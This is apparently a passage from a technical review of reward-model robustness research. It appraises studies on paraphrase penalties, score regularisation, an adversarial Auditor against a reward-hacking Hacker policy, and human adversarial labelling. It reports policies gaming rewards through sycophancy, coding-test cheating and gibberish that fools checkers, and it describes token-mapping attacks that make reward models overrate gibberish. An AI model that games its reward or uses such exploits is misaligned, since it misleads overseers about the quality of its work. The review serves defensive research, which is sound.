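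Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat-Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But slightly more than half of that improvement comes from the penalized model's lower starting accuracy, 66.4% instead of 70.6%.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs is the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. This argument is stronger for the leading models, whose developers probably watched their RewardBench scores, than for a model trained only on HelpSteer2. Still, a model can benefit from quirks like the boxed answers even if nobody tuned it to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues did not test the model on human votes.

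Another odd result is that the penalty did little to help with paraphrases in two categories. On Chat-Hard, the ordinary model lost 6.6 points when responses were paraphrased, and the penalised one lost 6.4. On Reasoning, the loss rose from 4.9 points to 5.5. Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a paraphrase can obscure the subtle error that made one answer worse. The penalty may also work more by making the model's scores more stable in general than by training it to recognise paraphrases.

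Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a model on responses selected this way. The penalised reward model led to better responses in every setting, and these won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using the ordinary one. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have shared some preferences with the penalised model.

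To check whether length explained the results, they repeated the comparison using only responses whose lengths were within three tokens of each other. The penalised model won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 comparisons and could be off by 6 to 10 points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but 52% is too close to 50% to confirm an advantage after fine-tuning.

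### Why paraphrase training did so little at Waterloo

Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases also protected against quite different alterations. Tamber and colleagues found almost no such protection, as the success rate of simple edits fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things.

The biggest difference is the attack. Wu and colleagues designed their alterations without looking at any model's scores, and each pair gets one try per alteration. The Waterloo search scores up to about 131,000 edited texts and keeps whatever works. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly by one point, and edits shift that gap at random with a standard deviation of one point, a single edit reverses the ranking 16% of the time. If training cuts the standard deviation to 0.7, this falls to 8%, which would look like a large improvement on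 reWordBench. But the best of 131,000 such edits shifts the gap by more than four points before training and about three after, so the search reverses the ranking in both cases.

Paraphrase training raised the number of steps the search needed by about 31% for simple edits and 26% for both kinds of token swap. It therefore gave some protection, but far less than training on the edits themselves did.

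The two tests also differ in which responses they alter. Most reWordBench alterations affect both responses, so a change that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect which response ranks higher. The Waterloo edits affect only the rejected response, and any increase in its score helps the attack.

The Waterloo researchers may also have trained less strongly for robustness than Wu and colleagues did. Even at their high setting, they required the development loss to stay below the ordinary model's, whereas Wu and colleagues accepted lower accuracy on ordinary pairs. Wu and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty gave more protection against one alteration, which pastes the chosen response in front of the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. However, the weights in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the studies used different losses.

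In the Waterloo results, the paraphrase-trained model at medium strength had the lowest development loss of any method (0.171) but also the lowest average accuracy (62.7%, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model). Smaller scores could explain this. If a model ranks 93 of 100 pairs correctly and seven wrongly, each by four points, its average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.30. Halving every score lowers the loss to 0.27 without changing any ranking, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A paraphrase penalty encourages smaller scores because they also shrink the gaps between paraphrases. The lower loss may therefore reflect less overconfidence rather than more accurate rankings.

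Running the Waterloo attacks on the reWordBench model and the reWordBench alterations on the Waterloo model would be a fairly easy way to test these explanations, but neither team did this. Crome's lead over ordinary training on reWordBench has the same limit, since it doesn't show how Crome would fare against a search.

### Keeping the average score at zero

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on overconfident scores. The paper uses "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model keeps improving on data like its training set while it stalls or gets worse on unfamiliar data. The term usually refers to a policy exploiting a reward model.

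A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Its last layer, with weights $W$, turns that list into a score:

$$r(x,y)=\|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\psi$ is the angle between $W$ and $h$. The Bradley-Terry loss always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Hong and colleagues found that $\|W\|$ stayed close to 1 during training, so the wider gaps had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the two hidden states in a pair kept growing, and the lengths of the hidden states spread out. They blame this spread for the poor results on unfamiliar data.

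*When Distance Distracts* (2025) also examines how distances between hidden states affect training with this loss, and proposes a normalised version called NormBT.

Hong and colleagues' own remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch $B$ of preference pairs, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,\ell})\big]\right)^2,$$

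which is zero when the scores in the batch add up to zero. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.001. The penalty uses no new responses or labels at all.

How the penalty reduces extreme scores is less clear than Hong and colleagues suggest. As defined, it pushes every score in a batch equally, in proportion to the batch average. Scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 average zero, so they have no penalty, and the same is true of 30, 10, −10 and −30. The gradient given in the paper instead pushes each score in proportion to its own value, which would correct outliers the most.

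The penalty does have a weak effect on the spread of scores over many batches. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two scores in a pair. If midpoints have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ across prompts, the expected penalty is $\lambda(\mu^2+v/|B|)$. Training therefore discourages pairs in which both scores are very high or both very low, but only very slightly with 128 pairs per batch. The penalty doesn't depend on the gap within a pair, which the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening. Hong and colleagues measured a smaller spread of hidden-state lengths with BSR, but this may have a different cause.

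Their other experiments only partly support the diagnosis. A loss that widens the gaps further did worse than ordinary training, as they predicted. But a loss that divides out the size of the scores did worst, although it should have fixed the problem most directly.

### Four tests on unfamiliar data

The four over-optimisation tests use ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labelled with ArmoRM. The first test uses the training prompts with other responses from the same 17 language models. The other three use new prompts, responses from four new language models, or both.

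The last three tests use Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, so accuracy changes by half as much as $\tau$. The table shows the effect of BSR in percentage points.

| Reward model | Familiar data | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
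| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +0.1 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

The gains are small but consistent, and mostly larger on unfamiliar data, as they should be for a robustness method. The Qwen 1.5B model hardly changed. ArmoRM supplied both the training and test labels, so a one-point gain means the reward model matches ArmoRM better on new text. People might not agree with ArmoRM, but the result does separate robustness from any new information about quality.

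In the abstract of the ICML version of their paper, Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on "complex preference prediction tasks". These are the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the better answer is the plainer one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the Skywork collection scored 47.8% on them with ordinary training and 52.1% or 55.7% with BSR, depending on the weight of the penalty. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell, and the overall score stayed at about 70%.

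So BSR reduced this reward model's reliance on style by making it less inclined to favor elaborate answers, but it didn't improve the model's overall accuracy. Its gains in accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate were offset by losses when the right answer was more elaborate.

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each 8B reward model. With BSR, the policy's answers were about 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, a relative gain of 7%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a gain of 0.6 points is well within the sampling error. The shorter answers are the more impressive result, because the win rate did not fall.

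Milder training pressure could also explain the shorter answers. During policy training, the ordinary reward model's scores ranged from about −11 to −5, while the BSR model's ranged from about −1 to 1. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so unless the researchers rescaled the scores, the KL penalty weighed about three times as much relative to the reward in the BSR run. The Waterloo researchers avoided this problem by rescaling their rewards.

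### A detector that leaves the reward model alone

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen throughout and trains two other models against each other. The Hacker is a policy that learns to get high rewards without being detected, and the Auditor is a small neural network that learns to detect reward hacking.

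The Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state for a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good. Its good examples are preferred responses from the training data, which the researchers also check against a measure suited to each task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's responses might deserve their high scores, so Beigi and colleagues select them with the formula

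$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ is close to 1 if moving from the rejected response to the Hacker's shifts the hidden state in the same direction as moving from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G$ is 2. The Hacker's response looks like an exploit if $C$ is 0.2, which makes $S$ 1.6, but it may simply be better if $C$ is 0.9, which makes $S$ 0.2.

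The Hacker's reward is the frozen model's score plus $0.5\log A$, so it loses reward when the Auditor suspects it. After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor as well and train an ordinary policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. A response with a reward of 0.9 keeps 0.71 if $A=0.89$ and $\gamma=2$, but only 0.04 if $A=0.21$. The rewards have to be positive for this to work, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

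The most useful comparison uses the same Hacker's responses in two ways. One is to train the Auditor on them, and the other is to retrain the reward model on them in the usual adversarial fashion. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B policies:

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker data | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
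| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Here sycophancy means dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating means, for example, writing a program that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Retraining reduced both but lowered the policy's helpfulness by almost nine points. The Auditor reduced them further and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. Its lead was similar with the study's two other language models. Adv-RM prevented each kind of hacking less well than retraining on the Hacker's responses did, which fits its difficulty with errors that two reward models share.

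Some robustness also transfers to problems the Auditor wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as far as one trained on length (162). It helped much less with code, reducing cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

The advantage over retraining may be smaller than it looks. For each task, Beigi and colleagues used the $\gamma$ and Auditor size that worked best in their experiments, and the retrained reward model may not have been tuned as much. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the overall comparisons.

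The figures for the Auditor's own accuracy are hard to reconcile too. On sycophancy, it reportedly misclassified 6.8% of one class and 8.6% of the other. With those error rates, it should rank a genuine response above an exploit at least 85% of the time, but the reported figure is 82%. The two results presumably come from different test sets, with the error rates measured on the easier one.

Even allowing for these doubts, the policies improved substantially. But the reward model was frozen, so it gives every response the same score as before, and its accuracy on human votes can't have changed. A study that tested only the reward model would have found no effect.

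Together, the reward model and the Auditor seem to amount to a new reward model that did learn from adversarial responses, since the policy only ever receives their combined score. Beigi and colleagues didn't test whether this score agrees with people better than the original reward model's does, though running it on the PPE votes would take little compute. The combined score may well be no better for sycophancy. The original model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, whose labels tend to favor agreement with the user, so a score that stops rewarding agreement may predict those labels less well.

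## People who write or label the adversarial responses

Most of the methods so far, including Adv-RM, assume which responses are bad instead of asking people. The original proposal relied on human labels. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues noted that a reward function is usually fixed, so it can't respond when a system learns to exploit it. They suggested turning it into an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly but a human labels as low in reward. They said this agent has to be more powerful than the system in training, presumably because the system would otherwise find exploits that the agent had missed.

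### Contractors paid to fool a classifier

In an early experiment, people both wrote and labelled the adversarial responses. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired contractors to fool a classifier that detects injuries in fiction. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier estimates the probability that a character gets injured in the new sentence. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another.

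Redwood trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts with their continuations. Contractors then wrote texts that described an injury but scored below 5% on the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

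Redwood also had people label all of these texts. Contractors were supposed to submit a text only if they believed it contained an injury, but the labellers marked only 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious. They marked 21% of GPT-3's paraphrases as injurious. Some of the remaining texts may have been marked "Unsure", but assuming that every submission contained an injury would have produced many wrong labels.

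Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. With the tool, they took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Texts that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the training left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

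Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. Of 2,447 injurious continuations in a new random sample, the original classifier missed two, and the retrained ones missed two or three. The classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations before adversarial training and 24.5% after. But a classifier that misses two cases in 2,447 has almost no room to improve, so this test could really only have detected a decline in accuracy.

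The comparison is also limited by differences between the classifier and a reward model. The classifier makes a yes-or-no judgment with a fairly clear definition, while a reward model ranks responses on which reasonable people differ. Redwood could let the classifier reject a quarter of all harmless sentences because the language model can easily generate another, and raters found the remaining sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. This approach doesn't work for a reward model, because lowering one response's score moves another up the ranking. Redwood also didn't train a policy against the classifier.

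Four months later, the first author, Daniel Ziegler, judged the project more negatively in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the username dmz (2022). Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, a researcher using the tool wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, because their instructions were to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and Redwood had updated the classifier only once while they were using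 the tool.

Ziegler advised retraining after many small batches and rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures. Both suggestions would make sense for reward models. If people earn a fee for any bad response that the reward model scores above a good one, they will probably submit responses that are only slightly worse than the good ones. Paying them according to how much worse other readers find the response would produce more useful examples.

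### A game that searches for comparisons to label

Formenti and colleagues return to the 2016 plan, in which a machine searches and people decide. The two players in their game both start as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and writes an alternative. If $p_i$ is preference model $i$'s predicted probability that people would prefer the first response, and $\bar p$ is the average over all five models, their disagreement about the pair is

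$$V = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

Training rewards the Follower for a high $V$ and the Leader for a low one, and a KL penalty keeps both close to the original Qwen model. The preference models don't change during the game.

The Leader is trained to prevent disagreement, even though the search is meant to find it, because a Follower facing a fixed opponent can learn tricks that work only against that opponent's style. On an instruction-following test, a Follower trained against a fixed Leader followed every instruction in 28.3% of prompts, compared with 35.1% for one trained against a Leader that was also learning.

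On 2,500 prompts not used in training, the game raised the average $V$ from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The standard deviation of the five predictions was typically about 7 percentage points before training and 12 after. Formenti and colleagues flag a comparison for labelling if its $V$ is high enough to rank in the top tenth of comparisons from the untrained policies. After training, 33.7% of comparisons passed this threshold.

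The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was used in place of human annotators. It judged each comparison 11 times, and the majority verdict was used. There were 1,600 comparisons from the trained policies and 1,600 from the untrained ones. Of the trained policies' comparisons, 9.6% were both flagged and wrongly ranked by the preference models' average, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies.

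This looks like a clear success for the game, but it counts errors per comparison generated. Generating text is cheap, and the scarce resource is human labels. The ranking of the two pairs of policies reverses if one asks how often a label would reveal an error:

| Comparisons sent for labelling | Share that the preference models ranked wrongly |
|---|---|
| Trained policies, all | 19.4% |
| Trained policies, flagged only | 29.7% |
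| Untrained policies, all | 34.3% |
| Untrained policies, flagged only | about 44% |

The last figure is the 4.4% divided by the 10% of comparisons that the threshold selects. Someone with a fixed labelling budget would find more errors by having the untrained policies write about three times as many responses and labelling the flagged ones. Even labelling a random selection of the untrained policies' comparisons would find slightly more errors than labelling the trained policies' flagged ones.

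Part of the difference may come from near-ties, since two answers from the same untrained model are often about equally good, and correcting a near-tie is worth little. If we count only errors where at least nine of the 11 verdicts agreed, the share is about 22% for the trained policies' flagged comparisons and 26% for the untrained ones', too small a difference to tell which is higher. The game could still be worthwhile if it finds kinds of errors that ordinary responses don't reveal, but Formenti and colleagues did not test whether it does.

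A simpler signal, how close the average prediction is to 50%, was also better than $V$ at finding errors on existing responses. Among the tenth of comparisons closest to 50%, 47.5% were errors, compared with 40.6% among the tenth with the highest $V$. But this signal would be useless as the goal of the game, because the Follower could copy the Leader's answer word for word and every model would predict exactly 50%.

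Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the comparisons they found, so their experiment did not measure whether retraining would change held-out accuracy. Any gain would have been in agreement with DeepSeek rather than with people.

### New labels on the current policy's responses

More commonly, researchers collect human labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. This needs no separate attacker, because policy training already searches for responses that the reward model overrates.

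Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round, and the reward models they trained had only 70 million or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

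Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels also did much better than the first round, with no more data, so labels on the current policy's responses seem to help by more than adding data. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original version each round, because a policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had learned to exploit the reward model.

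*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Real annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, either after reading a finished conversation or while chatting with the character themselves. Nie and colleagues retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model each time a new batch of labels arrived. The table shows its accuracy on the December 2024 batch.

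| Trained on labels up to | Finished conversations | Live chats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 66.9% |

The first three rows are a proper test on held-out human judgments, because the December labels didn't exist when those models were trained. Two more batches raised accuracy by 4.4 and 3.3 points, which is encouraging, although the improvement wasn't steady and the table doesn't include the number of pairs. The much larger jump in the last row came from training on the December batch itself. Most of what the reward model learned from a batch therefore seems to have been specific to that batch, and its accuracy on the next one was always far lower.

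The policy also exploited the reward model between rounds. For version 12, the reward model scored the new chatbot's replies above the old one's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure. But in a week-long test with real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta was training for engagement, though it isn't the same as quality. The share of replies with emoji had also jumped. Repeated labelling and a filter on differences in length and emoji had not prevented the failure. Meta now treats a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning.

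Meta's staff also made at least one fix that closely resembles adversarial training. The chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model scored the English replies higher. To correct this known failure, Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs and new examples for training the policy directly. On a test set of hard cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

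None of these studies trained one reward model on adversarial comparisons and another on the policy's ordinary responses, with the same number of human labels for each, and then compared the two on new human votes. That would be the most direct test of whether deliberately searching for adversarial responses is worth the effort.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Preference models can disagree about a comparison because they lack data or because people are divided about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first by disagreement among models and the second by disagreement among annotators. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that, for classifiers in general, more labels help when the model lacks data, but collecting more information about each case is more promising when the labels themselves vary. For a chatbot, that could mean finding out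 what the user wants the answer for.

In principle, $V$ measures only the lack of data. For any five predictions,

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i(1-p_i) + V .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about which response a person would choose, and the first term on the right is the average uncertainty in the individual models' predictions. If all five models predict 50%, that term equals the total and $V$ is zero. If two predict 90%, two predict 10% and one predicts 50%, the average prediction is still 50%, but $V$ is 0.128, about half of the total, so only this second comparison would be flagged.

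The separation is less clean in practice. Each prediction is $\sigma(z_i)$ for some underlying score difference $z_i$, and when the $z_i$ are fairly close together,

$$V \approx \big[\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\big]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

The same spread in $z$ therefore gives a $V$ nearly eight times as large when the average prediction is 50% as when it is 90%. Flagging by $V$ favors cases where the average prediction is near 50%, and in some of those cases it is near 50% because people disagree.

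One of Formenti and colleagues' high-variance examples may be of this kind. The user asks for a better verb for "this sentence about punctuality" but doesn't include the sentence. The Leader points this out and makes a tentative suggestion, while the Follower just offers a phrase. People could reasonably prefer either response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in human-labelled preference data come from causes such as underspecified requests and differences in response style, which challenges the usual assumption that they are random noise. DeepSeek's 11 verdicts can't show whether people would disagree, because they measure only how consistent one model is with itself.

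If annotators would disagree about a comparison, but developers label it once and add it to the training data as a correction, the reward model learns one annotator's taste. If the disagreement is about style, this could even create a new spurious feature. Some researchers try to model the disagreement instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on datasets with several annotations per comparison, so that they predict the spread of scores as well as the average.

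Disagreement among annotators can hide a reward model's improvement, as Meta's data show. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in one set of user conversations. Training on these judgments raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. When they scored the model against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, its accuracy started at 59.0% and ended between 58.9% and 60.2%, depending on how they built the training set. PPE has one vote per comparison, so a similar gain from adversarial training could go undetected there. Unanimous pairs are a more sensitive test, but they leave out the questions on which people disagree.

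Single labels were good enough for training. The reward model trained on one random label per pair scored 71.0% on the unanimous pairs, and the one trained only on unanimous pairs scored 70.9%.

### What the labels would cost

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) puts the cost of a human preference label at 66.8 cents, based on reading 304 words at 11 cents per 50 words. Shorter texts cost less to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling whether a TikTok comment was hate speech cost 8.3 cents with people and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2.

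At $0.668 per label, finding an error would cost about $2.25 among the game's flagged comparisons and about $1.50 among the untrained policies'. Having people write adversarial texts costs more. At the TikTok study's rate of about $12 an hour, the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed would cost $5.20, and skilled writers probably charge more.

Adversarial pairs also need more than one label each, even though single labels work for ordinary training. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and annotators make random mistakes on 10%. Adversarial training keeps the pairs where the label contradicts the reward model. The annotator is right and the model wrong on 18% of all pairs, and the reverse is true on 8%, so nearly a third of the kept labels would be wrong. Asking two more people about only the contradictory pairs, and keeping those where the majority still contradicts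 the model, cuts the share of wrong labels to about 8%. This takes roughly 1.5 labels per pair overall, compared with three if every pair were labeled three times.

All 1,000 pairs that Adv-RM adds would need the extra human opinions, and three judgments on each pair would cost about $2,000. The method's extra computing costs about $1,800 at the Amazon price quoted in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. Human labels would therefore roughly double the extra cost, but the total would still be small for a company that trains language models.

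## Gibberish that leading reward models score above GPT-5 answers

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that produce text consisting mostly of repeated code fragments and scraps of many languages. Two leading open reward models score this text far above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The attacks need no human labels because the text is obviously not an answer.

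Adv-RM's attacker writes text directly, so it rarely strays far from natural language. Zhang and colleagues get round this limit by converting the attacker's response before the reward model scores it. A program replaces each token with an unrelated one by a fixed rule, so four ordinary words might become a bracket, a programming term, a Czech word and half a Turkish one. The attacker's only feedback is the score, from which it learns to write responses that score highly once converted. Unlike Adv-RM, the attack needs no second reward model.

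One version of the attack takes its rule from a mismatch between two models' vocabularies, and the other shuffles a vocabulary at random. Zhang and colleagues trained the attackers on prompts from real chatbot users, then tested them on 100 prompts from a different collection, generating eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Adv-RM used a much lower threshold, the average score of a small chat model's answers.

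### What the reward models scored highly

The main target was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' evaluation. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version ranked sixth.

| Text scored | Llama: average score | Llama: share above GPT-5 | Qwen: average score | Qwen: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
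| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, vocabulary mismatch | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mismatch version's 16-point lead on the Llama model implies odds of about ten million to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

One prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack response repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among punctuation and foreign-language fragments. The Llama model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. That 43.75 is almost equal to the attack's average over all prompts, which suggests that the prompt has little effect on the gibberish's score. Results on the Qwen model fit this too. Only 57 shuffled responses didn't beat GPT-5's answers, and 48 of them came from six prompts, probably ones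 where GPT-5's answer scored unusually well.

Attacks of this kind don't always carry over to new prompts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes optimised token strings that raised the scores given by reward models for maths reasoning. For one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the gains disappeared on new problems. Zhang and colleagues' attacks seem to be more general.

The attacker had to search for gibberish that scored well. Random tokens scored poorly, so the reward models don't simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. The conversion doesn't explain the result either. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, even lower than random tokens, and only 1.1% of responses beat GPT-5.

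### The effect of length

The high scores depend on nearly the whole response. Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatch version's responses at various lengths and scored them with the Llama model. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens but over 30 at the full 2,048.

They take this as a sign that the extreme scores need a long enough sequence. But the attacker received scores only for complete responses, so nothing in its training encouraged a high score partway through. The last 256 tokens might matter more for their content than for the length they add. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so a developer shouldn't assume that limiting length would prevent such attacks.

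### Good accuracy alongside extreme errors

The same Llama reward model is among the most accurate on both RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE. Those test sets contain ordinary responses, so they don't measure how the model scores gibberish.

A search limited to readable text skips almost all possible token sequences, because nearly all of them are gibberish. That count overstates what the search misses, since most gibberish scores badly and an ordinary policy would rarely write it. But the attacks show that some failures outside readable text are much larger than those inside it, and that a search can find them reliably.

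Skywork's developers didn't train either reward model on responses generated to fool it, so these examples don't show that adversarial training fails. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on their own examples to future work.

### Would a policy ever write this?

The usual KL penalty may keep a policy so close to ordinary language that it never produces such text. The attack avoids this restriction because any KL penalty on the attacker would apply only to what it writes before the conversion.

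Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated how much it would cost a policy to use an optimised string. If the starting model writes the string with probability $q$ and the trained policy writes it with a much larger but still small probability $\alpha$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

The paper's best string against Starling 7B-alpha, an older reward model, had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms). The average reward would rise by only 0.019 by the paper's reported scores, although the paper gives 0.026. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty would be 0.67, about 35 times the gain in reward.

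Zhang and colleagues' gibberish gets a much higher reward. At the same $\beta$, a 26-point lead over GPT-5's answer would offset the penalty for about 526 nats of KL divergence per response. But the Starling string required about 10 nats per token, and at that rate 2,048 tokens would require over 20,000. The total would be lower because repetition makes later tokens more predictable, and perhaps also because many variants of the text work. Even so, the average would have to fall to about a quarter of a nat per token for the lead to offset the penalty. Reward scales differ between models, so this is only a rough estimate, but it indicates that an ordinary KL penalty would easily keep a policy from learning to produce the gibberish.

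There is an exception if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a policy raises its average reward by one point by writing, once in every 1,000 responses, something that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. If the starting model writes such responses one time in a billion, the KL divergence between the two is only 0.014 nats. If it writes them with probability $e^{-1000}$, the divergence is about 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model while being no more useful. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors. The newer attacks don't overturn that finding, because they show how high scores can go, not how often a normal policy would produce responses with such scores.

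A policy also has to find the high-scoring gibberish. Random tokens score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama model, and the text still scores below those answers during most of a successful attack. A policy that starts from sensible answers would therefore lose reward for a long time before gaining any. The attacker avoids this loss because the conversion makes it start with nonsense.

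In practice, policies often find readable ways to raise their reward before they find gibberish. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to reply as a clinical counsellor and another to write stories. By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

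Gibberish does sometimes turn up in ordinary training, though. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on maths problems, using a fine-tuned language model to check its final answers against the correct ones. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to fool the checker with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. On a fixed set of tests, the checker had accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.6% afterwards. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the original. The fixed tests were a poor guide to what the policy would find in training.

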